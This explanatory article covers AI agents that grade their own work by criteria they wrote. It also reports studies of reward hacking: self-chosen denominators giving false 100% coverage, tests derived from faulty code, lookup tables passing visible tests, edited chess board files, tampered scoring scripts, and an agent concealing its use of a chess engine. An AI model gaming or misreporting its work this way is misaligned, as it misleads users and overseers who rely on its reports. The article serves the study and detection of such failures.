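# Self-serving evaluation: AI agents that write their own success criteria, and the separation of executor from evaluator

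## What does it mean for an AI agent to set and grade its own test?

Self-serving evaluation occurs when an AI agent judges its own work by criteria it created, and those criteria guarantee or favour the verdict that it succeeded. For example, a user asks an agent to collect every article that a magazine has published. The agent downloads the articles it finds, uses that number as the total published, and reports 100% coverage, although the archive holds several times as many. The articles may all be genuine and the calculation is correct, but the user wrongly believes that the collection is complete.

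Something close to this has happened in experiments. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026), a report on a system for running such agents, describes a single agent working on archives of government announcements and historical publications that reported 100% coverage after finding 15.9% of what was there.

An agent, in this setting, is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, runs its steps and decides when it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together. A success criterion is the rule by which a result counts as done or good, including any threshold, test or total that the rule relies on. The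 executor is the role that does the work. The evaluator is the role that decides what counts as success, measures it, or both. One model can fill both roles. (Xie's vocabulary differs: in the Forage papers the role that does the work is the "Planner", and "Executor" names a plain program that runs scripts and decides nothing.)

### Three jobs

Evaluation involves two jobs, writing the standard and applying it, which different parties can do. In the archive case, the agent did both, as well as the work being evaluated. It collected the articles, decided that the number collected would serve as the total, and did the sum.

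The problem in that case comes almost entirely from the agent writing its own standard. An outside auditor who recomputed the figure using the agent's total would also get 100%, so independent grading doesn't help if the executor has already chosen the denominator.

In other tasks, the criterion is sound but the agent applies it badly. An agent building a web page might adopt the criterion "the save button stores the user's changes" and then mark it as met without pressing the button. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that the flight is booked, but the criterion is met only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

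Real systems divide the jobs in various ways, and an executor that has no part in the final grading may still help write the test. In an engineering post on long-running software projects, Anthropic describes a harness in which one agent, the generator, wrote the code and another, the evaluator, clicked through the running application and graded it. A human engineer wrote the broad grading criteria. Before each stretch of work, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify success, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two went back and forth until they agreed on what "done" meant. One of these agreements contained 27 criteria.

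| Setting | Does the work | Writes the standard | Applies the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archive case | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| A coding benchmark with a test suite | The agent | The benchmark's designers | A program that runs the tests |
| Anthropic's software harness | Generator agent | A human engineer in outline; both agents in detail | Evaluator agent |
| Forage, as Xie describes it | Planner agent | Evaluator agent | A program computes the score; the Evaluator agent interprets it |

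### What was found and what exists

When the task is to collect things, the success criterion usually takes the form of a fraction. The numerator is the number of items the agent found. The denominator is the total against which the result is measured. Two different fractions share the same numerator:

- Reported coverage = items found ÷ the total that the system itself takes to exist.
- Recall = items found ÷ the total that really exists.

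Suppose the magazine's archive holds 200 articles. The agent finds 50 and concludes that there are only 50. Its reported coverage is 50/50, or 100%, but its recall is 50/200, or 25%. If the agent then finds a partial index listing 80 articles and adopts 80 as its total, its reported coverage drops to 50/80, or 62.5%, which is closer to its recall. Recall is still 25% because the agent has collected no more articles.

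A little algebra connects the two figures:

recall = reported coverage × (assumed total ÷ true total)

With the partial index, that gives 62.5% × (80 ÷ 200) = 25%. Reported coverage therefore equals recall only when the assumed total is right. An agent that underestimates the total reports coverage that is too high. Coverage that is too low is a less common complaint, but it can happen when an agent overestimates the total by counting the same item several times.

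Numerators can also be wrong, because duplicates and records that don't belong in the collection inflate them. An agent can check for these errors by inspecting the files it has, but it can't check the denominator this way because it doesn't have the missing articles. Xie calls the resulting error denominator blindness, which means mistaking everything one has found for everything that exists. An agent can make this error while sincerely estimating, without setting out to write a formula that yields 100%, although some agents do end up writing such formulas.

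### Closed and open tasks

An agent's freedom to set its own success criterion depends on the task. In a closed task, someone sets the criterion before the agent starts, typically as a test suite or an answer key. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, are closed. The agent receives a reported problem from a real software project, and its solution counts as a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking tests that already worked.

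A closed task ensures that the executor's own results did not shape the criterion, but it doesn't guarantee that the criterion is good. Anthropic mentions an audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which found that a test could require a script at a particular file location that the instructions had never specified. An agent could do the job properly and still fail. In a different case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test as written because it found a loophole in an airline's booking policy, which led to a better result for the customer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt had passed.

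A closed task can test completeness, but it takes work to build. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests how agents answer when access rules hide part of the relevant evidence from them. It uses document collections written for the benchmark, so the documents required for a complete answer were known in advance, and no human grader had to judge whether an answer was "complete enough". It also includes questions that the agent can answer fully from what it is allowed to see, because otherwise an agent could do well by always declining to answer. The paper argues that failure on this task can be measured only because the collections are artificial. This is plausible, and a little discouraging, because document collections outside a benchmark aren't written to make a complete answer known in advance.

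In an open task, nobody has defined "complete." Xie defines an "open-world task" as one where both the number of items and what makes an item acceptable are unknown. He treats openness as a matter of degree, and his test tasks show why. One asked for proteins linked to type 2 diabetes in UniProt, a curated protein database, where a structured query nearly supplies the total. Another asked for every desktop graphics card that NVIDIA released between 1990 and 2024. That total depends on whether a card sold with two kinds of memory counts once or twice, and on how to count a card that another manufacturer sold under its own name. Six runs with the same model produced totals from 265 to 303.

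The agent's recall for these cards has no definite value until somebody decides what counts as a card. The magazine archive, by contrast, contains a definite number of articles, so recall there has a definite value even if nobody knows it. Some tasks have nothing to count. For example, a research report should be comprehensive, but Anthropic notes that the standard differs for a market scan, a check on a company before an acquisition and a scientific report, and that experts may disagree about whether a given report meets its standard.

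According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify their own behaviour, a substantial share of the work people give to agents has no formal success criterion. Zhang and colleagues start from the same problem in *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026). Systems in which agents create and revise their own skills are designed as if a reliable measure of quality already exists, but many real applications don't have one.

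The agent still has to stop at some point, which pushes it into writing its own criteria. In a closed task, passing the tests can end the run. In an open one, the run ends when the budget runs out, a person steps in, or the agent decides it has finished. Running out of budget is no evidence that the work is complete. People can supply the missing judgment, and Xie describes this as the usual arrangement today, with users repeatedly sending agents back to sources they missed and correcting them when they claim to be finished too early. But this takes up the human attention that the agent was supposed to save. If no one steps in and the agent decides to stop, it is applying a criterion, even if it never wrote one down. If the user has asked for a percentage, the agent also needs a denominator.

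### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding agent hacks its reward when it edits a failing test to make it pass instead of fixing the bug.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or systems start optimising for the measure. A school that drills its pupils on past exam papers may raise their marks without teaching them much more. The same can happen when one AI model grades another. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* warns that an agent which improves itself against such a judge is likely to adapt to the judge's biases, and recommends using a different judge for the final results.

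In these examples, somebody else supplied the measure, and the score did not reflect whether its purpose had been met. An agent that writes its own success criterion can get a perfect score more easily, without tampering with anything, by choosing a measure that its work already satisfies.

### The term and the older worry

The term "self-serving evaluation" comes from Xie's April 2026 report on Forage V2, which defines it in two slightly different ways. In the introduction, it is the tendency of an agent grading its own work to conflate "I tried hard" with "I succeeded". In a later table, it is an agent designing its evaluation to guarantee its own success. A stricter grader can correct the leniency in the first definition, where the standard itself may be reasonable, but cannot correct a test that the work is certain to pass. The later definition is more useful because a reader can find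 the problem by reading the criterion itself.

The worry about judging one's own case is far older than computers. A Roman imperial decree of 376 AD barred anyone from deciding his own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke ruled that the College of Physicians could not judge a dispute to which it was a party. In *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay supporting the proposed American constitution, James Madison wrote that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause". He reasoned that a personal interest in the outcome is sure to distort the verdict and may well make the judge dishonest. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, however, calls the principle an exaggerated and misleading half-truth.

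Madison's reason applies only partly to AI agents. It rests on interest, and it is far from clear that the agent in the archive has an interest in looking successful, though training may have given it one. Even without such an interest, ignorance is enough to produce the false report. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal version of this point. If an agent perceives two situations identically, it must report the same thing about itself in both, so the report cannot indicate which situation it is in. Suppose the agent's search tool returns the same 50 articles whether the archive holds 50 or 200. The agent might suspect, from general knowledge of magazines, that 50 is too few, but it would suspect this just as strongly if the archive did hold only 50.

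The proof covers only what the agent has perceived so far. It shows that no amount of candour or reflection about those 50 results would have revealed the other 150. The agent might still have found more by trying another search or opening the site's index. A separate evaluator with the same search tool and the same 50 results would have no better grounds for doubting the total.

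## How can criteria an agent writes guarantee its success?

An agent can wrongly report success because it lacks information or because a success criterion gives a perfect score however bad the work is.

### The general form

Let S(x, c) be the score, from 0 to 1, that a piece of work x gets under a criterion c. If someone else fixes c, the agent can change its score only by changing x. It may do that in ways nobody wanted, as in ordinary reward hacking, but the score can still vary with the work. An agent that chooses both x and c can leave x unchanged and look for a c under which S(x, c) = 1.

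It will nearly always find one. At worst it can use "the folder contains the files that are in the folder", which every folder satisfies. So if the agent may choose c after seeing x, the best score open to it is the same for good and bad work:

max over c of S(x, c) = 1, for every x

If the agent always takes that option, a reader learns nothing about x from a score of 1. If the agent instead commits to c before it starts work, it can't fit c to the result, so its score depends on the work. But it can still choose a c so easy that almost any result passes.

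Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, proved a related limit. Suppose a system accepts or rejects each change an agent makes, using only evidence that the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the system rejects a change that does no harm, and β the probability that it accepts a change that makes things worse. Then

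α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that any observable event has in the two cases. If the evidence looks exactly alike in both, TV is 0 and the error rates add up to at least 1, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. A self-score that is always 1 is evidence of this kind. If TV is 0.2, the errors add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 0.4. The limit is conditional. An agent's own tests can be informative, provided their results differ between good changes and bad ones.

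In the same researchers' main experiment, programs that scored well on the agent's own tests often played badly. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari video games. Over ten rounds, the agent could edit both the program and the tests it used to judge the program, while the researchers measured real performance in games the agent never saw. All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5's program for the game Seaquest had a perfect self-score but earned 0 points, while random play averages 68.4. The hidden games also behaved slightly differently from the ones the agents could practise on, so part of the gap comes from conditions the agents had no way to test.

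### Dividing by whichever number is larger

An ablation of Forage's first version had the same agent do the work and write the script that scored it. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part was doing. Xie illustrates the result with the rule "denominator = max(estimate, collected)". Under this rule, the script divides by the agent's own estimate of the total or by the number of items collected, whichever is larger.

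Call the number collected C, the agent's estimate E and the true total N. Then

reported coverage = C ÷ max(E, C)

If E is at most C, the denominator is C and the result is C ÷ C, exactly 100%. If E is larger than C, the result is C ÷ E, which is below 100%. N appears nowhere in the formula. Take an archive of 1,000 articles from which the agent has collected 159, figures that match the 15.9% recall Xie reports elsewhere:

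| Agent's estimate (E) | Denominator | Reported coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 159 | 100% | 15.9% |
| 200 | 200 | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If the archive held 10,000 articles, recall would fall to 1.59%, but the reported figures would not change. The agent that estimated 200 articles would need to find only 41 more to report 100%, and its recall would then be 20%.

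Xie's table of results describes coverage in this ablation as at least 100% "by construction", which doesn't quite fit the rule. Because max(E, C) is never smaller than C, coverage under this rule can't exceed 100%, and it is below 100% whenever E is larger than C. Coverage can exceed 100% only if it is calculated as C ÷ E and the estimate is too low, as in 159 ÷ 120 = 132.5%. Either the agents in the ablation used more than one formula or the table is loosely worded.

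The difference matters because a score above 100% is a useful warning. In one of Xie's later runs on NVIDIA graphics cards, where a separate agent kept the total, the system collected 299 records against an estimate of 254. The plain fraction gives 118%, partly because the estimate allowed for 15 cards in the GeForce FX series when there were 25. The system stored a lesson for future runs that it should investigate and raise the total when the number collected exceeds the number expected. The max rule would have scored the same data as 299 ÷ 299, or 100%, which would not have revealed that the estimate was too low.

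### Three ways to report 100%

The max rule is easy to confuse with denominator blindness, and both are easy to confuse with stopping as soon as one's own checks pass. With 159 articles out of 1,000, all three can produce the same report:

| Error | What the agent computed | Reported | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator blindness | 159 ÷ 159, because its searches suggested that only 159 exist | 100% | An independent count of the archive |
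| Self-serving denominator | 159 ÷ max(120, 159) | 100% | Reading the formula |
| Stopping when its own checks pass | 12 of 12 checks passed, such as "every article has a title and a date" | 100% | A check for missing articles |

With denominator blindness, the formula still returns the right answer when the total is right, whereas a script that divides C by C has no total to correct. The max rule falls between these two cases. An estimate of 1,000 would lower its result to 15.9%, but the rule hides the surplus that might have led the agent to revise the estimate.

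A set of sensible checks can still leave out what the user cares about. Xie saw agents treat a passing score as proof that the task was finished, but the score dropped when an evaluator made the scoring script stricter. In one run it went from 100% to 88% and back to 100%. A separate evaluator can make the same mistake if it accepts its own checks too early.

The max rule gives an incomplete collection a false 100% only if the agent has already underestimated the total. The rule gives 100% only when E is no larger than C, and C is below N for any incomplete collection of genuine, distinct items, so E must also be below N.

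### Tests copied from the code

Agents commonly write software, where the success criterion is often a test. An agent that writes the test itself can be sure of passing if it derives the expected answer from its own code.

Suppose a shop asks for a function that adds 20% tax, and the agent types 2% by mistake. The agent then runs the function on a price of 100, gets 102, and writes a test that requires 102. The test passes, and it will fail if somebody later corrects the tax rate.

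Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, describe a faulty function from a Java library. It was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but it returned "different" when Java stored the same letters in two different types of object. A language model that read the faulty code wrote a test requiring that answer. Zhao and colleagues call this a misguided test, one that passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. They used 11 models to generate tests for 318 faulty Java functions and compared them with tests generated from the corrected versions. Reading the faulty code significantly increased the number of misguided tests and reduced the number of tests that caught the fault.

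How common such tests are depends a good deal on the project. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 past changes to three Python projects and planted small faults in them. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one, with up to six attempts to make the test pass. Finally, the researchers ran every test on both versions:

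| Project | Tests | Pass only on the faulty code | Pass only on the correct code | Pass on both | Fail on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 3,483 | 16.9% | 2.6% | 64.6% | 15.9% |
| Qiskit | 3,355 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 69.5% | 19.7% |
| pandas | 9,578 | 16.9% | 4.8% | 41.4% | 37.0% |

Tests that protected the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. Existing tools of this kind worsen the imbalance because they keep a test only if it passes on the code being tested. A test that reveals a fault fails on the faulty code, so the tool repairs or discards the test. Applying that rule to the counts above removes every test that reveals the planted fault and raises the share of tests that protect it to 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

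These figures come from one fairly small model and from artificial faults, such as a reversed comparison, which may not resemble the mistakes an agent makes. The model was also testing code it had not written. An agent that misunderstood the request while writing the code might do worse, since its tests would be based on the same misunderstanding.

Such tests tend to stay in a project once added. Charoosaei and colleagues followed them through later changes to the three projects, and between 83% and 91% still protected the original fault at the end.

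The sign of this problem is an expected value that matches the code's output but has no basis in the request. Mutation testing addresses a different problem, tests that don't catch broken code. It breaks code on purpose and checks whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses it to penalise such tests, and found that better models write fewer and more precise tests. But the tax test above would do well on a mutation check, because changing 2% to 3% in the code would make it fail. Only a comparison with the request shows that its expected value of 102 was wrong.

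Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to hide the code from the test writer. A model first describes what the function is meant to do, and the test writer sees only that description. Adding the description helped little when the test writer could still see the code. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the faults.

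### What a passing self-written test is worth

Agent-written tests can still be useful. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from a model that could retrieve extra context caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The sample is small and the human tests were general-purpose, but the result suggests that models do more than write tests that copy what the code does.

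Whether agent-written tests help seems to depend on the quality of the test writer. *ExecCritic* (2026) had one agent write tests and another use the results to repair code. GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without generated tests, 85.7% with tests written by GPT-5.6, and 89.7% with feedback from the benchmark's own tests. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, generated tests added only 0.7 percentage points, while feedback from the benchmark's tests added 11.8. Qwen-3.5-35B, a smaller model, solved 61.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with no tests. It did worse with Qwen's tests and better with GPT-5.6's.

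Agents that write more tests don't necessarily solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told four models to write more tests or fewer, the number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

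Chen and colleagues also found that these files contained more lines that print a value than lines that check one. A check fails if the value is wrong, whereas printing a value sets no criterion, so the agent has to decide whether the value looks right after seeing it. Printing values is often a sensible way to investigate a bug, but it is poor evidence that the agent has fixed it.

### Thresholds, missing cases and weak baselines

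An agent can use a fair measure but choose the pass mark after seeing the result. Suppose it trains a spam filter, measures an accuracy of 71%, and then reports that it has met its target of 70%. The evidence is that the target first appears in the transcript after the measurement. Guo and colleagues list lowered thresholds among the easy ways for an agent to pass its own verification, but they do not report how often agents did this.

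One of Xie's graphics-card runs is a mild case. The task set a soft coverage target of 90%. The evaluator calculated a worst-case figure of 89.1%, judged it to be within tolerance, and stopped. The concession was small, and the word "soft" arguably allowed it, but the agent made it while acting as evaluator. Keeping the executor away from the threshold therefore does not prevent the evaluator from relaxing it.

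Leaving out the failures has a similar effect. If an agent has to convert 100 documents and 20 of them crash the converter, it can label those 20 "unsupported" and report 80 out of 80. Two signs of this are a total that shrinks during the run and a list of skipped items that closely matches the list of errors. The test tools described above are a documented example. Charoosaei and colleagues counted 626 generated tests that correctly revealed a fault, and the usual acceptance rule would have removed all of them from the suite because they failed.

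Some exclusions are right. On Xie's protein task, six records lacked biological pathway information, and an early version of the score would have treated this as incomplete work. A check of UniProt confirmed that the information didn't exist there, which is a reason to exclude the missing fields whether or not the agent found them hard to collect.

An agent can also compare its work with a weak baseline. For example, an agent that builds a sales forecast can compare it with a forecast of zero sales every day and report a large improvement. The sign of this is a baseline that performs well below something already available, such as last year's figures or the previous version of the program.

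Guo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on the Atari game Breakout, requiring each new program to beat a trivial baseline. With four of the six models, the final programs scored lower on average than with no rule. A program can beat a trivial player while losing skills that the previous version had. The result shows that beating a weak baseline proves little. Because the researchers chose the baseline, the result doesn't show how often agents would choose a weak one themselves. Each model had only three runs and the scores varied widely, so it is safer to conclude that the rule didn't reliably help than that it did harm.

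### Rubrics that describe the finished work

Reports and designs have no obvious total to score against, so an agent may grade them with a rubric, a list of qualities that the work should have. If it writes the rubric after finishing the work, the rubric can end up describing what it made. An agent asked to compare the main suppliers of a part might cover five of them, leave out prices, and then give itself full marks for "covers five suppliers" and "includes a comparison table". The rubric items match the report's headings, so anything the request mentioned but the report left out is missing from the rubric too.

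The closest documented case comes from *DecoEvo*, a system that revises an agent's methods and its grading rubric together as the agent improves. It was built partly to reduce repeated emphasis on criteria the agent already satisfies. Such emphasis is a milder problem than a rubric copied from the finished work, but it also produces high marks that carry little information.

In the most extreme case, the only criterion is the agent's own belief that it has done well. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) included such a baseline, which accepted a change whenever the agent edited files and explained why the edit was an improvement. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, so the system accepted every change.

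### Why none of this needs intent

An honest agent can write any of the criteria above, though the accusation implied by "self-serving" may sometimes be fair. A programmer might well add max(E, C) to a script to stop a progress bar from going past 100%. The agent that typed 2% for the tax rate may sincerely believe that 102 is the right answer. An agent may not break any rule by writing its own tests, unlike one that tampers with somebody else's, which usually does.

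Evidence from software tests suggests how this happens. A test writer often has no fuller description of the desired behaviour than the faulty program itself, so the writer can easily treat what the program does as what it should do. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, describes getting the expected answer right as a central challenge for the field, because a test can agree with a faulty program. Zhao and colleagues also measured the probabilities that models assigned to competing tests. Faulty code shifted these probabilities towards tests that matched the fault, which can be explained without assuming that the models planned for the code to pass.

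An agent with a failing test can change the code or the test, and changing the test is often quicker. If it keeps changing one or the other until everything passes, it selects for code and tests that agree, whether or not either is right. Guo and colleagues write that the failure "does not require explicit cheating", and one of their experiments supports them. They allowed agents to make their Breakout tests stricter but never weaker, which should have helped if open weakening of the tests were the main problem. The final programs of four of the six models again scored lower on average than with no rule, while average self-scores stayed at 0.89 or above. An agent can keep adding strict tests for situations its program already handles.

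An agent can also write reasonably demanding criteria. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a small set of checks for each test environment before deployment, using the environment's policies and tool descriptions. The model could not revise the checks later. After each attempt, the checks examined the resulting records as well as the agent's account of its actions, and a failed check could trigger one retry. The checks tended to be conservative, and agents that used them did better than agents without them on two benchmarks, τ²-bench and AppWorld. When the researchers removed the components one at a time, only removing the retry lowered performance in every repeat. The environments came with written policies and records that the checks could query, so much of the standard existed before the model wrote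 its own.

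## How does this relate to agents cheating on tests set by others?

Agents also get undeserved passes on tests that other people wrote. An agent can exploit a gap in such a test without changing it, or it can alter the test or the code that computes the score. An agent that writes its own test has even more control, because it sets the standard as well as doing the work.

| What the agent does | What it controls | Rule it breaks | What can expose it |
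|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a gap in a fixed test | Its own work | Often none in writing | Tests the agent has never seen |
| Alters the test or the scoring code | Its work and the measurement | Usually a ban on editing the test, stated or obvious | A comparison with the original files |
| Writes the test | Its work and the standard | None, if writing the test was part of the job | A comparison with the user's request |

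As before, S(x, c) is the score of work x under criterion c. An agent that tampers with a test replaces the c that someone else set. An agent that writes its own test is allowed to choose c, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

### Exploiting a gap

An early example in programming involved GenProg, a system that evolved programs by trial and selection. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a task in which GenProg had to sort a list, but the test checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg returned an empty list, which always counts as in order.

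Gaps of this kind are harder to see in large programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured them on 30 programming tasks. The smallest was a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest was an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers kept back a second set that checked the same features in combination. In the database task, for example, one visible test joined two tables and another grouped rows, while a held-out test did both in a single query. The specification required such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The measure was a subtraction:

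gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In roughly 2,000 runs, agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code usually passed nearly all the visible tests but scored much lower on the held-out tests. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the harness searched for better versions of the program.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. (The abstract gives 28 points and leaves out the percentile.) The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

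The researchers call this the "reward hacking gap", and the name fits some of the runs. In one, Codex had to build a compiler for C. It stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent was partly responsible, because it kept the lookup table for its higher score on the visible tests.

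Most failures looked different. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the pieces couldn't share information. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues say that this wasn't deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 on the C compiler. Some of these programs were probably hard to write. The gap shows how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but it doesn't measure how often agents cheated.

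Deliberate cheating can be far more common under other conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy, 33% of the agents cheated. Cheating later spread between agents.

### Hidden tests and model judges

Held-out tests catch a lookup table easily but are worse at distinguishing cheating from honest mistakes. *EvilGenie* compared them with a language-model judge. The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and gave each agent a folder containing the tests, which it could read and edit. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. The judge saw the problem and the agent's final solution, and people reviewed the suspicious cases.

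Fourteen solutions from the three commercial coding agents passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, and three were shortcuts that worked on many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests did not catch three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed every visible and held-out test. Some agents wrote answers into their code and still failed the visible tests, so a search for solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones would have missed these cases.

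GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it made one false accusation and missed no known hack. Gabor and colleagues found that adding held-out tests to the judge improved detection only slightly. The evidence is limited, however, because the study had only 12 confirmed hacks, and people reviewed only 27 solutions in full, so the study could have missed hacks that escaped every detector. Contest problems are also short, and the researchers note that judges in another study did considerably worse on SWE-bench, where the code is larger.

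The remaining nine problems had faulty tests. Some rejected valid answers, and others contradicted the problem statement. These produced far more cheating:

| Agent | Wrote test answers into its code, 145 sound problems | Same, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

The percentages in the last column represent four, three and two problems, and all three models are now old. The pattern still makes sense, because some of the faulty tests accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones, so an agent could hardly pass them without copying the expected output.

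### Altering the test or the score

An agent that tampers with a test can cheat even if the test has no gaps. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts that OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs.

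Machine-learning work is vulnerable to tampering because the program that computes the score is often a file in the agent's own folder. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, labelling images and classifying the sentiment of sentences. The instructions asked the agents to improve the score and didn't suggest tampering. When the agents could edit the scoring script, tampering succeeded in half of the runs. The researchers then locked the evaluator by computing the score with an untouched copy of the script stored elsewhere. No tampering succeeded after that, but the median run took about 25% to 31% longer.

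The zero follows from the design because the system ignores the agent's copy of the script. Edits to that copy can't change the official score, even if the agent keeps making them. This is a good reason to lock an evaluator, but it isn't evidence that locking makes agents behave better.

The 50% figure is also hard to interpret because it pools two agent designs in equal numbers and was the same for both language models tested. One design tampering in every run and the other never tampering would produce that result. The models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen (7 billion), both tiny by current standards. Larger models seem to tamper less often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with several kinds of shortcut, including tampering with functions that affect the evaluation, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%.

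Locking the evaluator also leaves other ways to cheat. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that either edited the scoring script or read the test data during training. Locking the evaluator stopped only the edits, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the leaks. Using both defences stopped both attacks in all 120 scripted runs for each model. The agents that acted without a script never tried to read the test data.

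An agent that edits a test isn't always trying to fake a result. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini changed the test script after an early failure, apparently because it thought the script mishandled input and output. Its changes also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking, although the final solution was correct and passed the original script. They also accept that it could be desirable to fix a faulty test so that it allows every correct answer.

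In other cases, agents try to find the success criterion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they did so largely to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Writing the test

None of these detection methods works well on an agent that wrote its own criterion. One example is the agent that divides the number of articles it collected by max(E, C), the larger of its own estimate and the number collected. A comparison of files would find no tampering, because the agent's script is the original. Locking the script would protect the bad formula from later changes. The judge in *EvilGenie* had instructions to look for hard-coded answers, edited tests and solutions that read the answer file, and this script involves none of these. Held-out tests could expose the problem,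 but whoever wrote them would need to know what the archive contains. *SpecBench* could use held-out tests because its specification already determined what a correct program would do.

The user still has a fair complaint, because they wanted to know how much of the archive was missing. But their complaint is that the agent chose a bad formula, and it had permission to choose one. In the chess experiment, by contrast, anyone can point to the edited board file.

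Whether an agent has cheated depends largely on what the user allowed. An agent that changes a test's expected value from 120 to 102 has broken a rule if the user said "don't touch the tests". If the user said "update the tests where necessary", the same change may be part of the job, and a reviewer has to work out whether 102 is correct. A user can also make a poor choice of criterion a violation by giving more specific instructions in advance. For example, if the user requires the total to come from the site's own index, an agent that divides by its own count has disobeyed, and a reviewer can see this in the script.

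An agent can be wrong very often without breaking any such rule. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, one agent claimed an improvement in each of 54 cycles, but a measurement it couldn't access showed no gain, or a loss, in 56% of them.

### When the criterion is undefined

Sometimes another person sets the test but leaves a key term open, and the agent has to decide what it means. In November 2026, Hoang repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong engine (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The instructions said that the test measured "your ability" to play, and only a win scored. Astra's environment included a second chess engine, and the instructions didn't forbid using it. Astra used this engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, but never mentioned it in its final reports.

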